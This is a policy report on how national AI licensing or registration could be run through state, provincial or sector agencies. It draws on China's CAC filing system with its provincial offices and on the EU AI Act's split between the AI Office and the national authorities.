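# Running National AI Licensing or Registration Through State, Provincial or Sector Agencies

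## What does it mean to delegate a national AI licence or register?

Governments license or register many activities that can injure people, such as flying aircraft, selling medicines and handling radioactive material. A licence is permission that a person or company must get before legally starting an activity. Registration requires them to enter an activity or system in an official record. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that by late 2023 US senators, AI researchers and the head of OpenAI had all called for licensing advanced AI. Many of these proposals concern general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other firms can build into their own products.

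A country that adopts a national AI licence or register also has to decide who runs it. Under delegated administration, one government makes the rules, and states, provinces or sector regulators handle applications, inspections or enforcement. The main worry is that different offices may treat similar applications or breaches differently.

### Licences, reviewed registers and bare registers

With a bare registration, a company submits a form, the office records it, and the company carries on. With a reviewed registration, an official reads the form and may ask questions or send it back. With a licence, the company has to wait for approval, which the office can refuse.

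The words "licence" and "register" are not reliable guides to how much force a regime has. A register that keeps a system off the market until an official approves the entry works as a licence. The terms have long overlapped in nuclear regulation, where the glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines authorization as written permission to conduct an activity and counts licensing, certification and registration as forms of it. A better test of an AI regime's force is whether a company may start before the regulator replies, and whether the regulator may refuse on the merits.

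A licence can also apply at different stages of a model's life. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, distinguishes setting up the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it to customers. Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, thinks licensing only deployment could be too late, because a rival country could steal the model from a badly secured data centre during training. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites the example of aviation, where the US regulator certifies an aircraft's design and separately certifies the manufacture of duplicates. The manufacturing certificate has no obvious counterpart in AI, since duplicating a finished model means copying a file.

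A bare register is easier to delegate than a licence. Fifty offices could keep a register about as well as one office could, provided they used the same form and agreed on who must fill it in. Licensing requires offices to judge whether a model is safe enough, which gives them far more room to differ.

### Seven tasks that can sit in different places

Someone has to write the criteria, receive applications, assess them, decide, inspect afterwards, punish breaches and hear appeals. An IAEA safety guide lists most of these tasks among the core functions of a nuclear regulator: regulations and guides, notification and authorization, review and assessment, inspection, and enforcement. It adds emergency preparedness and communication with interested parties but leaves out appeals. There is good reason to have a separate body hear appeals, since an appeal is worth little if the office that refused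 the application also decides it.

No principle requires one body to do all seven tasks. A provincial office could take in an application and check that it is complete, a national laboratory could test the model, the province could then decide, and a national tribunal could hear the appeal. Or the province could decide subject to a second review, in which a central body checks the decision before it takes effect. The EU AI Act already separates the tasks. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), national authorities designate independent bodies to assess high-risk systems before sale, market surveillance authorities check systems once they are on the market, and the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Whether a country has delegated licensing therefore has to be asked separately for each task.

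Splitting the work makes it harder to share findings, though. According to the IAEA guide, the functions inform one another: assessments help inspectors decide what to look at, inspections turn up matters for reassessment, and both may lead to new rules. Colleagues in one agency can share such findings informally, but two governments need a legal duty to share them and staff who read what they receive.

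### Four ways to arrange the offices

The arrangements differ mainly in who can give the deciding official an order.

- A single national agency handles everything from its headquarters.
- The national agency opens regional offices. Their officials sit closer to applicants but remain the agency's own employees, so headquarters can instruct them, overrule them or replace them.
- Independent states or provinces do the work under national rules. Their officials answer to their own governments, which also set budgets and priorities. The national government can correct them only through whatever powers the law provides, such as a second review or a step-in power to take the task back from a failing office.
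- Sector regulators handle AI in their own fields, so that a medicines agency takes diagnostic software and a banking supervisor takes credit scoring. They usually cover the whole country, which removes differences between territories, but each has its own statute and its own idea of an acceptable risk.

A national body that opens regional offices still does the work itself, so this is not strictly delegation. The offices do offer some of the same benefits, such as proximity and extra staff, without involving a second government.

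A country can mix these, for example by giving general-purpose models to a national agency and leaving particular uses to sector regulators or states. The boundary problems remain even if it chooses a single agency. Smith found no existing US department neatly suited to AI licensing and considered the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new body. Stanford HAI warned that an AI "super-regulator" could have redundant or conflicting jurisdiction, because so many agencies already regulate AI in some form.

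### Three kinds of consistency

Offices in a delegated regime can work from the same rule text and still reach different decisions on the same facts or enforce the rules differently.

Two states that administer the same national law can make different licensing decisions and enforce the law differently. Suppose the law forbids the release of any model with "dangerous capabilities" unless the developer has adequate safeguards, and a developer sends both states the same test results. State A accepts the developer's own tests and issues a licence. State B refuses because it wants an outside laboratory to repeat them. Now suppose State B relents and issues its licence, and a year later the developer lets its safeguards lapse. State A imposes a fine, while State B sends a letter.

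Neither state has obviously misread the law. Stanford HAI cautions policymakers against expecting uniform implementation without clear guidance, because a term like "dangerous capabilities" has no self-evident meaning and may not even be technically feasible to pin down. A legislature can produce the same text with one vote. Getting the same decisions and the same enforcement takes continuing work, and someone has to measure the differences before anyone can correct them. (Two examiners in a single national agency can disagree as well, so the fair test is whether separate offices disagree *more*.)

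State laws for large AI developers in the United States currently differ even in their text. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, New York will allow 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. A federal law that states administered would remove that difference but leave the harder ones.

### The general case for and against

The most practical reason to delegate is that the agencies already exist. Stanford HAI estimated that a licensing regime would need a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for testing before release, which would take months if not years to establish. A medicines regulator or a state labour department already has inspectors, lawyers and a complaints line. Its staff also know which local hospitals cut corners and which employers ignore letters.

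Workload supports the same conclusion, at least for a regime that reaches ordinary products. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records 72 new services and 49 new applications in the batch that China's regulator published in May 2026 under its national filing system, which covered only two months. A regime that also covered every company using AI to screen job applicants or price insurance would receive many more filings.

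Delegation may also help secure political consent, since states that have passed their own AI laws might accept a national one more readily if they help run it. It is less clear that they would accept national *licensing*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), observes that the strictest US state proposals on frontier models failed to win enough support, while more moderate ones became law.

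However, few people can assess an advanced model. Smith wrote in 2024 that machine-learning expertise was in industry and universities and was lacking in the federal government. If one national agency struggles to hire such people, dozens of smaller offices competing for them will probably do worse. An agency's existing staff are a weaker reason to delegate to it if they cannot assess advanced models.

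The next objection is that offices may diverge in their decisions, which is a more serious problem when applicants can choose their office. If one office's licence is valid nationwide, developers have a reason to apply wherever approval is easiest, a practice lawyers call forum shopping. Limiting each licence to the issuing office's area prevents this, but developers then need a licence from every office, and the strictest office can delay a national launch.

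Delegation can also slow the response to new developments. Smith considered speed possibly the most important attribute of an AI regulator. When a new way of misusing models appears, a single agency can change its test and tell its own staff, but with many independent offices, somebody has to persuade or compel each one to change, and some may need their legislature to act first.

### Why a model is not like a factory or a clinic

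A factory has a fixed location, so district inspectors can visit it, and most of the people it might harm live nearby. The same is roughly true of a clinic. Location determines which office is responsible, and a bad decision by that office does most of its damage in the area it covers.

An AI model can have ties to many states at once. Its developer may have its headquarters in one state, train the model in a second and serve users in all of them from rented data centres. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, and the location of the developer's headquarters does not alone determine whether the law applies. That test is sensible for one state's law, but if every state used it to issue licences, they would all have a claim on the same model. A delegated regime therefore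 also needs a rule that assigns each model to one office.

Copying makes mistakes harder to contain. A newly approved model can serve the whole country on the day of its release. Some developers publish models in full, as Meta did with Llama, and Smith notes that anyone can then download or modify them. Withdrawing the licence later would not remove those copies.

Strict decisions also spread beyond the users they cover. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence before exporting two models, Mythos and Fable, or giving any foreign person access to them. Anthropic answered that it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and it switched both models off worldwide. With months to prepare, a developer could probably screen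 users better. Still, separating users in Ohio from those in Indiana would hardly be easier than separating foreigners from Americans, so an order from a single state could have nationwide effects.

There would also be too few applications to divide among the states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies train frontier models, each once or twice a year. Companies release new versions more often than that, so suppose, generously, that ten developers each submit four models a year. One national office could handle those 40 applications. Split evenly among fifty US states, they would come to less than one per state each year, and no state office would get enough practice to become good at reviewing them.

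Deployers, by contrast, are the organisations that put AI to use. They are numerous, they have physical premises, and often some agency already inspects them. A hospital that relies on a diagnostic model, for example, is the same kind of organisation as the clinics in the older regimes. The workload and local-knowledge arguments for delegation are therefore much stronger for the uses of AI than for the underlying models.

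### What exists in December 2026

Most of the rules now in force fall short of licensing. China requires a filing and a pre-launch review for generative AI services. The EU has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). The UK has no AI statute and relies on voluntary testing of frontier models (Mondaq, *AI Regulation Under Pressure*). In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and New York also requires large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027. The federal approach is voluntary. Six companies signed a one-page accord on audits and internal controls in September (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026),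 and the mandatory bills in Congress have yet to become law (Tam, *United States*).

None of these four jurisdictions has a standing rule requiring developers to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model. China's filing system comes closest, but it applies to services and does not single out the most capable models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June executive order behind the voluntary framework, states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

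The export order to Anthropic came ten days later and imposed a real licence requirement on two named models. Commerce lifted it within about three weeks. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the department kept the right to reconsider and reimpose the requirement. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary framework now works as licensing without a statute. It points out that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model in June at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center is an advocacy group and a harsh critic of this administration, but these events do suggest that companies now treat federal consent as necessary. Because the administration has not published the framework, state and sector regulators would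 have no public criteria to apply and could not take over the work as it stands.

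## How does China run its AI register through provincial offices?

China has published its criteria for AI services, and its provincial offices already apply them. The national regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also regulates online content. Each province has its own cyberspace office, as does each city with provincial rank, such as Beijing or Shanghai. An application for a filing starts at the provincial office and ends at the CAC. The provincial office handles local registration, a lighter procedure, on its own.

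### Which services have to file

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and universities that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public there. A bank's internal assistant therefore needs no filing, and neither does a very capable model that a laboratory trains and uses only internally.

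Among public services, the Measures single out those with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". Officials read that wording broadly, though it sounds meant for social media. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. It concludes that the duty generally covers every public chatbot and image generator and, by some accounts, a few products meant only for business customers.

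The applicant's location determines which office takes the case. According to Mok (2024), in *Shanghai Municipal Cyberspace Administration, Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing*, a provider located in Shanghai submits its materials to the city's office. Foreign firms apply through their subsidiaries. Apple's Shanghai company submitted Apple Intelligence, and the filing was completed on 8 July 2026, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*. The rule gives every service one office, though a company with subsidiaries in several provinces presumably has some choice of where to file.

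### What the applicant hands over

Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau gives the clearest public account of the procedure in its *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration*. The applicant fills in a form on the model's functions, algorithm and training data. It attaches a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also supplies test accounts with and without additional content moderation, so officials can tell whether the model's own answers are acceptable or depend on a filter.

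A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, gives these documents their content. It took effect in November 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard defines 31 types of risk and sets numerical thresholds:

- A provider must sample each data source before collecting from it and again afterwards. It must drop the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
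- At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider's bank of test questions needs 2,000 or more, and the provider has to update it monthly.
- Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model should refuse the questions in one bank and answer those in the other.

The bank of questions a model is expected to answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by training its model to refuse all political questions.

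Eight of the 31 risks fall under violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity. The rest cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None specifically covers helping someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. CSET's note on an earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, described the draft's main purpose as preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET included pornography and defamation in that category, as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

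So the filing is an instrument of censorship as well as a safety check, and this limits what other countries can learn from it. The *procedure* could serve another purpose, since officials could put questions about pathogens to a test account as easily as questions about Taiwan. But China's experience with chatbots' answers is weak evidence on whether provincial staff can assess dangerous capabilities. ("Harming the national image" is also at least as vague as "dangerous capabilities".)

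### Province first, then Beijing

According to the Guangzhou guide, the company first obtains the form from the provincial office, then runs its own assessment and prepares the accounts. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the office is dissatisfied, it tells the company what to change, and the company applies again. Otherwise, the office forwards the case to the CAC, which reviews both the documents and the technology again. A company that passes this second review receives a filing number, while one that fails has to start the filing again.

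It is unclear whether every province runs its own tests. In 2024, some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices did, while others said that the offices only passed paperwork to the CAC. Bit Wise suggested that practice might differ by province but labelled this speculation. Lawyers also reported that the CAC had contracted tests out to other organisations, which they could not name. The Guangzhou guide describes provincial testing, but only for Guangdong.

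Scholars have disagreed about whether the filing is a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model, which is more like licensing. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan. The authorities get access before launch, may demand several rounds of retraining, and can keep a service offline in the meantime. For public services, the filing therefore works as a licence.

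The guide gives no deadline for either review. The only average available is from Beijing, where officials told a press conference in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, and credited one-on-one guidance for applicants (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). If that average covers only successful filings, it leaves out the worst cases. One lawyer told Bit Wise that nobody really fails, because a rejected company adjusts its model and tries again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time.

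Provincial offices announce completed filings on their WeChat accounts, and the CAC combines them into a national list. The provider must then display the model's name and number in its product. A company may have to file again after a material change. In November, for example, Apple completed a further filing to cover its tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *133 new generative AI services complete filing in September and October* (2026).

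Neither the CAC nor the provinces publish refusals or withdrawn applications, so nobody outside the system can check whether two provinces treat similar models alike. This is the largest gap in the evidence. The number of models that have not filed doesn't show how many were refused or withdrawn. The technology outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 percent of 305 Chinese models had filed, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have applied.

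Passing two reviews is weak evidence of how a company behaves later, or perhaps of how it behaved at the time. In 2026 the Ministry of Public Security had local police inspect AI services that had already filed or registered. More than 60 percent of the inspected companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of training data, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Over 60 percent of inspected firms have AI training data problems*. The standard covers these matters in detail. The police did not report how they chose the companies, so the figure may not hold for the whole industry. Still, the ministry itself concluded that a filing is an entry procedure and does not prove safety.

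### The local route and the older algorithm filing

Many companies build products on another company's model. If that model has a filing and the product calls it directly, for instance through an API (an interface that lets one program use another), the product needs only local registration. The provincial office registers the product and issues a number. According to the list in the Guangzhou guide, the applicant does not have to submit a security assessment report.

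This makes sense because the CAC has already examined the underlying model, so the local office mainly needs to know who is using it and for what. Companies have tended to assume that even this step is unnecessary. Mondaq's *Has Your Company Filed Its AI?*, a 2026 legal analysis, describes a firm that added a filed model to its product and assumed it was covered. The local office disagreed and made the firm correct the problem.

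Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, makes it harder to tell which of the two routes applies. According to the same analysis, a product normally stays on the local route if its developer only writes prompts or connects a database, while substantial retraining that produces an independently controlled model suggests that a full filing is needed. The public rules set no measurable threshold between the two, and many cases must be borderline. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) counted 201 filed models in the city in January, 109 of which companies had made by fine-tuning models that already had a filing. If another province treated fine-tuning more leniently, similar products there would skip the second review. No published evidence shows that this has happened, but fine-tuning is the most obvious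 area where provinces could diverge.

Official descriptions of the registration process differ slightly. The Guangzhou guide gives a single sequence of steps for filing and registration, including referral to the CAC, whereas the CAC's notices assign registration to local offices.

The algorithm filing is a separate, older requirement. It comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, and later rules extended it to synthetic media and generative AI. Companies file through a national website, entering their own details first, then a description of the algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. The 2022 rules let them file up to ten working days after launch. Lawyers told Bit Wise that this filing was largely a formality, with none of the repeated testing that a generative AI filing involves. Neither filing replaces the other, so a public chatbot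 may need both.

### The totals, and how provinces differ

The CAC's most recent notice, *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026*, reports 1,245 filed services and 955 local registrations by 31 October. The earlier figures in the table come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* for 2024, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *988 generative AI services complete filing by 30 June* (2026). The August figures come from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

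| Date | Filed services | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These are counts of services and applications, so they do not give the number of Chinese models or AI companies.

Local registrations more than doubled in ten months, while filings grew by two-thirds. In September and October, provinces registered 224 applications and the CAC completed 133 filings, so nearly two-thirds of the new entries took the local route. This saves the CAC a meaningful amount of work. The provinces save it less work on filings, because it still reviews every filing they forward. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the volume and was considering full review only for riskier models. Monthly filings have risen a good deal since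 then.

The Beijing and Shanghai offices screen more than two-fifths of the filings, while most of the others must receive few applications. Beijing Daily put the capital's share of filed models at 30 percent in January. That looks slightly high, since Beijing's 201 models would be 27 percent of the CAC's end-of-2025 total of 748. Shanghai had 213 filed services by 11 November, according to Cailian Press's *Shanghai: six more generative AI services complete filing* (2026), or about 17 percent of the national total.

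Local registrations are spread differently. Guangdong, home to Huawei and Tencent, had only 47 by 20 April, according to a headline on the Yicai page. Shanghai had 211 by 3 August, according to National Business Daily's *Shanghai adds 11 registered generative AI services* (2026). The gap of more than three months between those dates explains little of the difference. National registrations rose by 38 percent between the end of April and the end of August, and the same growth would have brought Guangdong to only about 65. Shanghai may have more firms building on other companies' models. Its office may also press them harder to register, or Guangdong's may send more of them through the full route. The counts don't show which of these explanations apply.

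There is little other evidence on provincial differences. Nobody can say whether Beijing's two-month average is fast, because no comparable figure has been published for other provinces. Lawyers told Bit Wise that companies' experiences could differ, but also that procedures changed from month to month, which would produce differences even within a single office. There is no good public evidence on whether some provinces demand more than the standard or subsidise firms that complete a filing.

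Provinces have a motive to help applicants. Beijing's municipal government advertises its first place in the national count in its campaign to become a model city for the digital economy, and the same office coaches and examines applicants. A second review by an agency with no stake in that ranking is a reasonable safeguard, but its strictness is unknown without refusal figures.

### Two superiors for every provincial office

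A provincial cyberspace office answers to both the CAC, which directs its professional work, and the provincial Party committee and government, which largely control its staff and money. Many Chinese agencies have this dual structure. Chinese officials call the vertical lines of authority *tiao* and the territorial blocks *kuai*.

The Party connects the CAC to the provincial offices. The CAC's website identifies it as both a state agency and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Provincial offices have the same dual identity. Mondaq's *China's Key Developments in Artificial Intelligence Governance in 2025* refers to Shanghai's office sometimes as the city's and sometimes as the city Party committee's. A provincial leader who tried to protect a local firm from the CAC would be resisting the Party, which also decides provincial leaders' promotions. Local favouritism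 is still possible, but open refusal would be very risky.

The central office's authority over provincial offices is easiest to see in national campaigns. In 2025 the central office ordered a drive against the misuse of AI, including services without a filing. Shanghai's office then directed 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, to remove offending products, and by June they had removed more than 2,700 AI agents. A second drive began in April 2026, and its first phase made missing filings and registrations a priority. That phase dealt with over 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to Mondaq's 2026 analysis. These totals cover several kinds of violation, so they can't be used to count the services that had failed to file or register.

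### How much would survive in a federation

A federation could copy China's application process fairly easily. States would accept applications and run a first test against a national question bank, and a national agency would issue the registration number. The national agency would need control over its own approval, but not authority over state officials. A lax state could forward a poor application but could not put the product on the national market by itself.

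The same arrangement is much less effective against a state that is slow, hostile or too strict. A second review covers only the applications a state forwards, so a state could block one by not acting on it. The CAC can put pressure on a provincial office through the Party as well as through its own instructions. A national agency facing an independent state government would need another remedy, such as letting applicants go directly to the national office if the state misses a deadline. China's published procedure contains no such deadline, presumably because the CAC has other ways to move a slow province.

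Local registration would be the hardest part of China's system to copy in a federation. The provincial office handles it without the routine second review that a filing gets, so consistency depends on common instructions and campaigns from the central government. In a federation whose constitution protects states from federal orders, a state might decide that fine-tuned models never needed a full filing, and the national agency could not order that state's staff to carry out a campaign to correct this. The agency would need its own inspectors, or at least the power to review individual registrations and reclassify them.

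## How do EU institutions and member states share AI supervision?

The European Union is closer to a federation than China is. Its 27 member states have their own governments, courts and budgets. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has no general power to give orders to national regulators, yet the AI Act relies on those regulators for most of its enforcement.

For most high-risk systems, the Act requires registration rather than a licence. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, checks the system against the rules, signs a declaration that it complies and enters it in a register. No official has to approve the entry. Some systems first need an assessment by an outside body, which is much closer to a licence. The EU's experience is therefore better evidence about keeping a register and enforcing common rules than about deciding licence applications.

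### The AI Office, the national authorities and the Board

The Commission's AI Office handles general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026, when the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

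Member states supervise most AI systems, the products and tools that people use. Each state must name at least one market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors outside assessors. One market surveillance authority also serves as the single point of contact.

Member states have wide freedom to choose these bodies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the appointments, reports that Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency and Hungary a government minister. A company that sells the same recruitment software across the EU may therefore deal with a telecoms regulator in one country and a minister in another.

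The AI Board is supposed to help these authorities apply the rules consistently. It has one representative from each member state and, as Marcelin explains, its job is to advise and coordinate. It can recommend a common interpretation of a rule, but it can't overturn a national decision. States that lack specialists can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had first met by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. They may have to pay for the advice.

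### What goes into the EU database

The Act provides for one central database of high-risk systems, so that companies don't have to register separately in each of the 27 member states. The database covers the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, recruitment, credit scoring and policing. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, does not have to be registered there unless it also has a listed use.

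The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 49* divides the duty as follows:

- Providers register themselves and each high-risk system before putting it on the market or into service.
- Public authorities that use such a system also register themselves and that use. Private companies do not, so the public could look up a city's use of a system but not a private employer's.
- Providers also register a system that has a listed use but that they have judged not to be high-risk.
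- Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that the public cannot see, with fewer details.
- Critical infrastructure systems stay out of the EU database. Providers register them nationally.

The last group consists of safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 49 covers their registration in a single sentence, which does not set a common form or specify whether the national registers must be public. States could easily keep incompatible records, then, for systems whose failure might affect several countries.

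The Act requires information outside the secure section to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable, according to SpringLex's *Article 71 EU database for high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III*. The Commission can see all of the secure section, but a national authority can see only its own country's part, as the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* explains. A French authority could not use the secure section to check whether German police had registered the same face-recognition system, or how they had described it.

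The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a prototype of the database, describes a short procedure in which a company proves its identity, fills in an online form for each system, and attaches its declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Providers of biometric systems also need a certificate from an outside assessor. The accepted proof of identity differs between member states.

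The full database does not exist yet. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission expects to open it only in the second half of 2027. Legislators postponed parts of the Act in 2026 but not Article 49, so the duty to register high-risk systems formally applies. However, they did postpone the rule that defines a high-risk system. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of Commission answers to member states, the Commission had explained that no system counts as high-risk until that rule applies, so the duty does not yet cover any systems.

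### The registration duty that the Commission wanted to drop

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the Act. One amendment would have ended registration for systems with a listed use that their providers judge not to be high-risk.

A recruitment tool might qualify for this exemption if it only sorts applications by job title, since the Act excludes narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk. The provider decides whether the exemption applies. The register is important because an authority can't dispute that decision unless it knows the system exists.

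The Commission argued that dropping the duty to register exempt systems would save companies money and remove the risk of punishment for failing to register them. In a second set of answers, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), the Commission called the change proportionate. Providers would still have to document their reasoning and show it to authorities on request. Authorities could still reclassify a system and fine a provider that had abused the exemption, and anyone could complain.

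These safeguards help, but only after somebody has noticed the system. An authority can't request the file on a product it has never heard of, and a rejected job applicant is unlikely to know which software sorted the applications.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the change and kept a simplified registration duty, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. They explain in the final text of the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that registration is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

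The simplification has a cost for national authorities, however. Providers no longer have to enter a summary of why they consider the system exempt, or the member states in which they sell it. An authority will be able to find the system, but the register won't show whether anyone sells it in that authority's country. (Article 49 still refers to the deleted list of states in its rules for the secure section, apparently an oversight.)

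### Fifteen months of missing authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. A month later, only seven appeared on the Commission's list, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). Marcelin found that the Commission's list of single points of contact had grown to eight by March 2026. On 17 June the Future of Life Institute counted nine states with both types of authority in place, 12 with a partial arrangement and six with neither.

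In November 2026, 16 of the 27 member states were still late. The Greek business outlet Oikonomikos Tachydromos, citing Politico, listed six without any authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Slovakia and Hungary. Another ten had made only provisional decisions awaiting formal approval. Germany had only a draft law when the tracker was updated in June.

These counts measure slightly different things, so the rise from seven to 11 gives only a rough idea of progress. They also conflict on Hungary, which the June tracker listed as finished because a 2025 decree had named both authorities. Even on the most generous reading, most states were more than a year late with a task that mainly involved choosing an existing agency and giving it legal powers.

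Shortages of money and staff are part of the explanation. "Most member states are almost broke," Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, told a conference in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*. He added that countries were losing AI specialists to companies that paid far more. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that a group of 31 digital rights organisations partly blamed the Commission, saying its weak response had encouraged governments to hesitate. Talk of postponing the Act, which began before the deadline, can't have helped either, since a government has little reason to rush to set up an authority for rules that may not start on time.

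The gaps have practical consequences because some of the Act's rules already apply. Bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI since August 2026. In a state without a market surveillance authority, nobody has the power to enforce these rules against a local company whose systems fall outside the AI Office's remit. The digital rights groups pointed to Hungary, which passed a law allowing facial recognition at Pride events although legal experts considered this use prohibited. Hungary's decree appointed a minister as the supervisor, which seems unlikely to solve this problem.

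Gaps in market surveillance also affect the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities. Every member state has named these bodies, but under the Omnibus they request documents about AI systems through the market surveillance authority. Where a state has no such authority, they have to rely on whatever powers other laws give them.

Member states that were late in setting up their authorities helped delay the rules for everyone. When the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties, they cited missing technical standards and the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". Duties for the uses listed in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The missing standards might have forced a postponement anyway, but a country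 that delegates a licence should expect the same pressure, because the slowest offices can hold back the rest if the start date depends on every office being ready.

The Commission cannot appoint an authority for Austria or take over Austria's share of the work, though the power to do so would have helped. It can sue a state for breaking EU law, but this often takes years. In November, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament from Germany, asked the Commission to begin such proceedings.

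### What the Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The Omnibus gave member states more time but also reduced their share of the supervisory work. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Council approved it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July.

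The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to cases where different companies in the same group developed the system and the model. It also put the AI Office in charge of supervising any AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission already supervises these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

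| Model or system | Supervisor under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model | AI Office |
| System from the same company or group as its underlying general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| System that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| System used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Other systems, including those built on another company's general-purpose model | National authorities |

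Under the exceptions in the second row, member states supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. Many of these fields already have specialist supervisors.

Member states also supervise most organisations that use AI. Suppose an employer in Madrid uses OpenAI's chatbot to rank job applicants. The AI Office supervises OpenAI as the provider, but a Spanish authority supervises the employer. If the ranking discriminates, it may be unclear at first whether the chatbot or the employer's instructions caused the problem, so the two supervisors will need to compare evidence.

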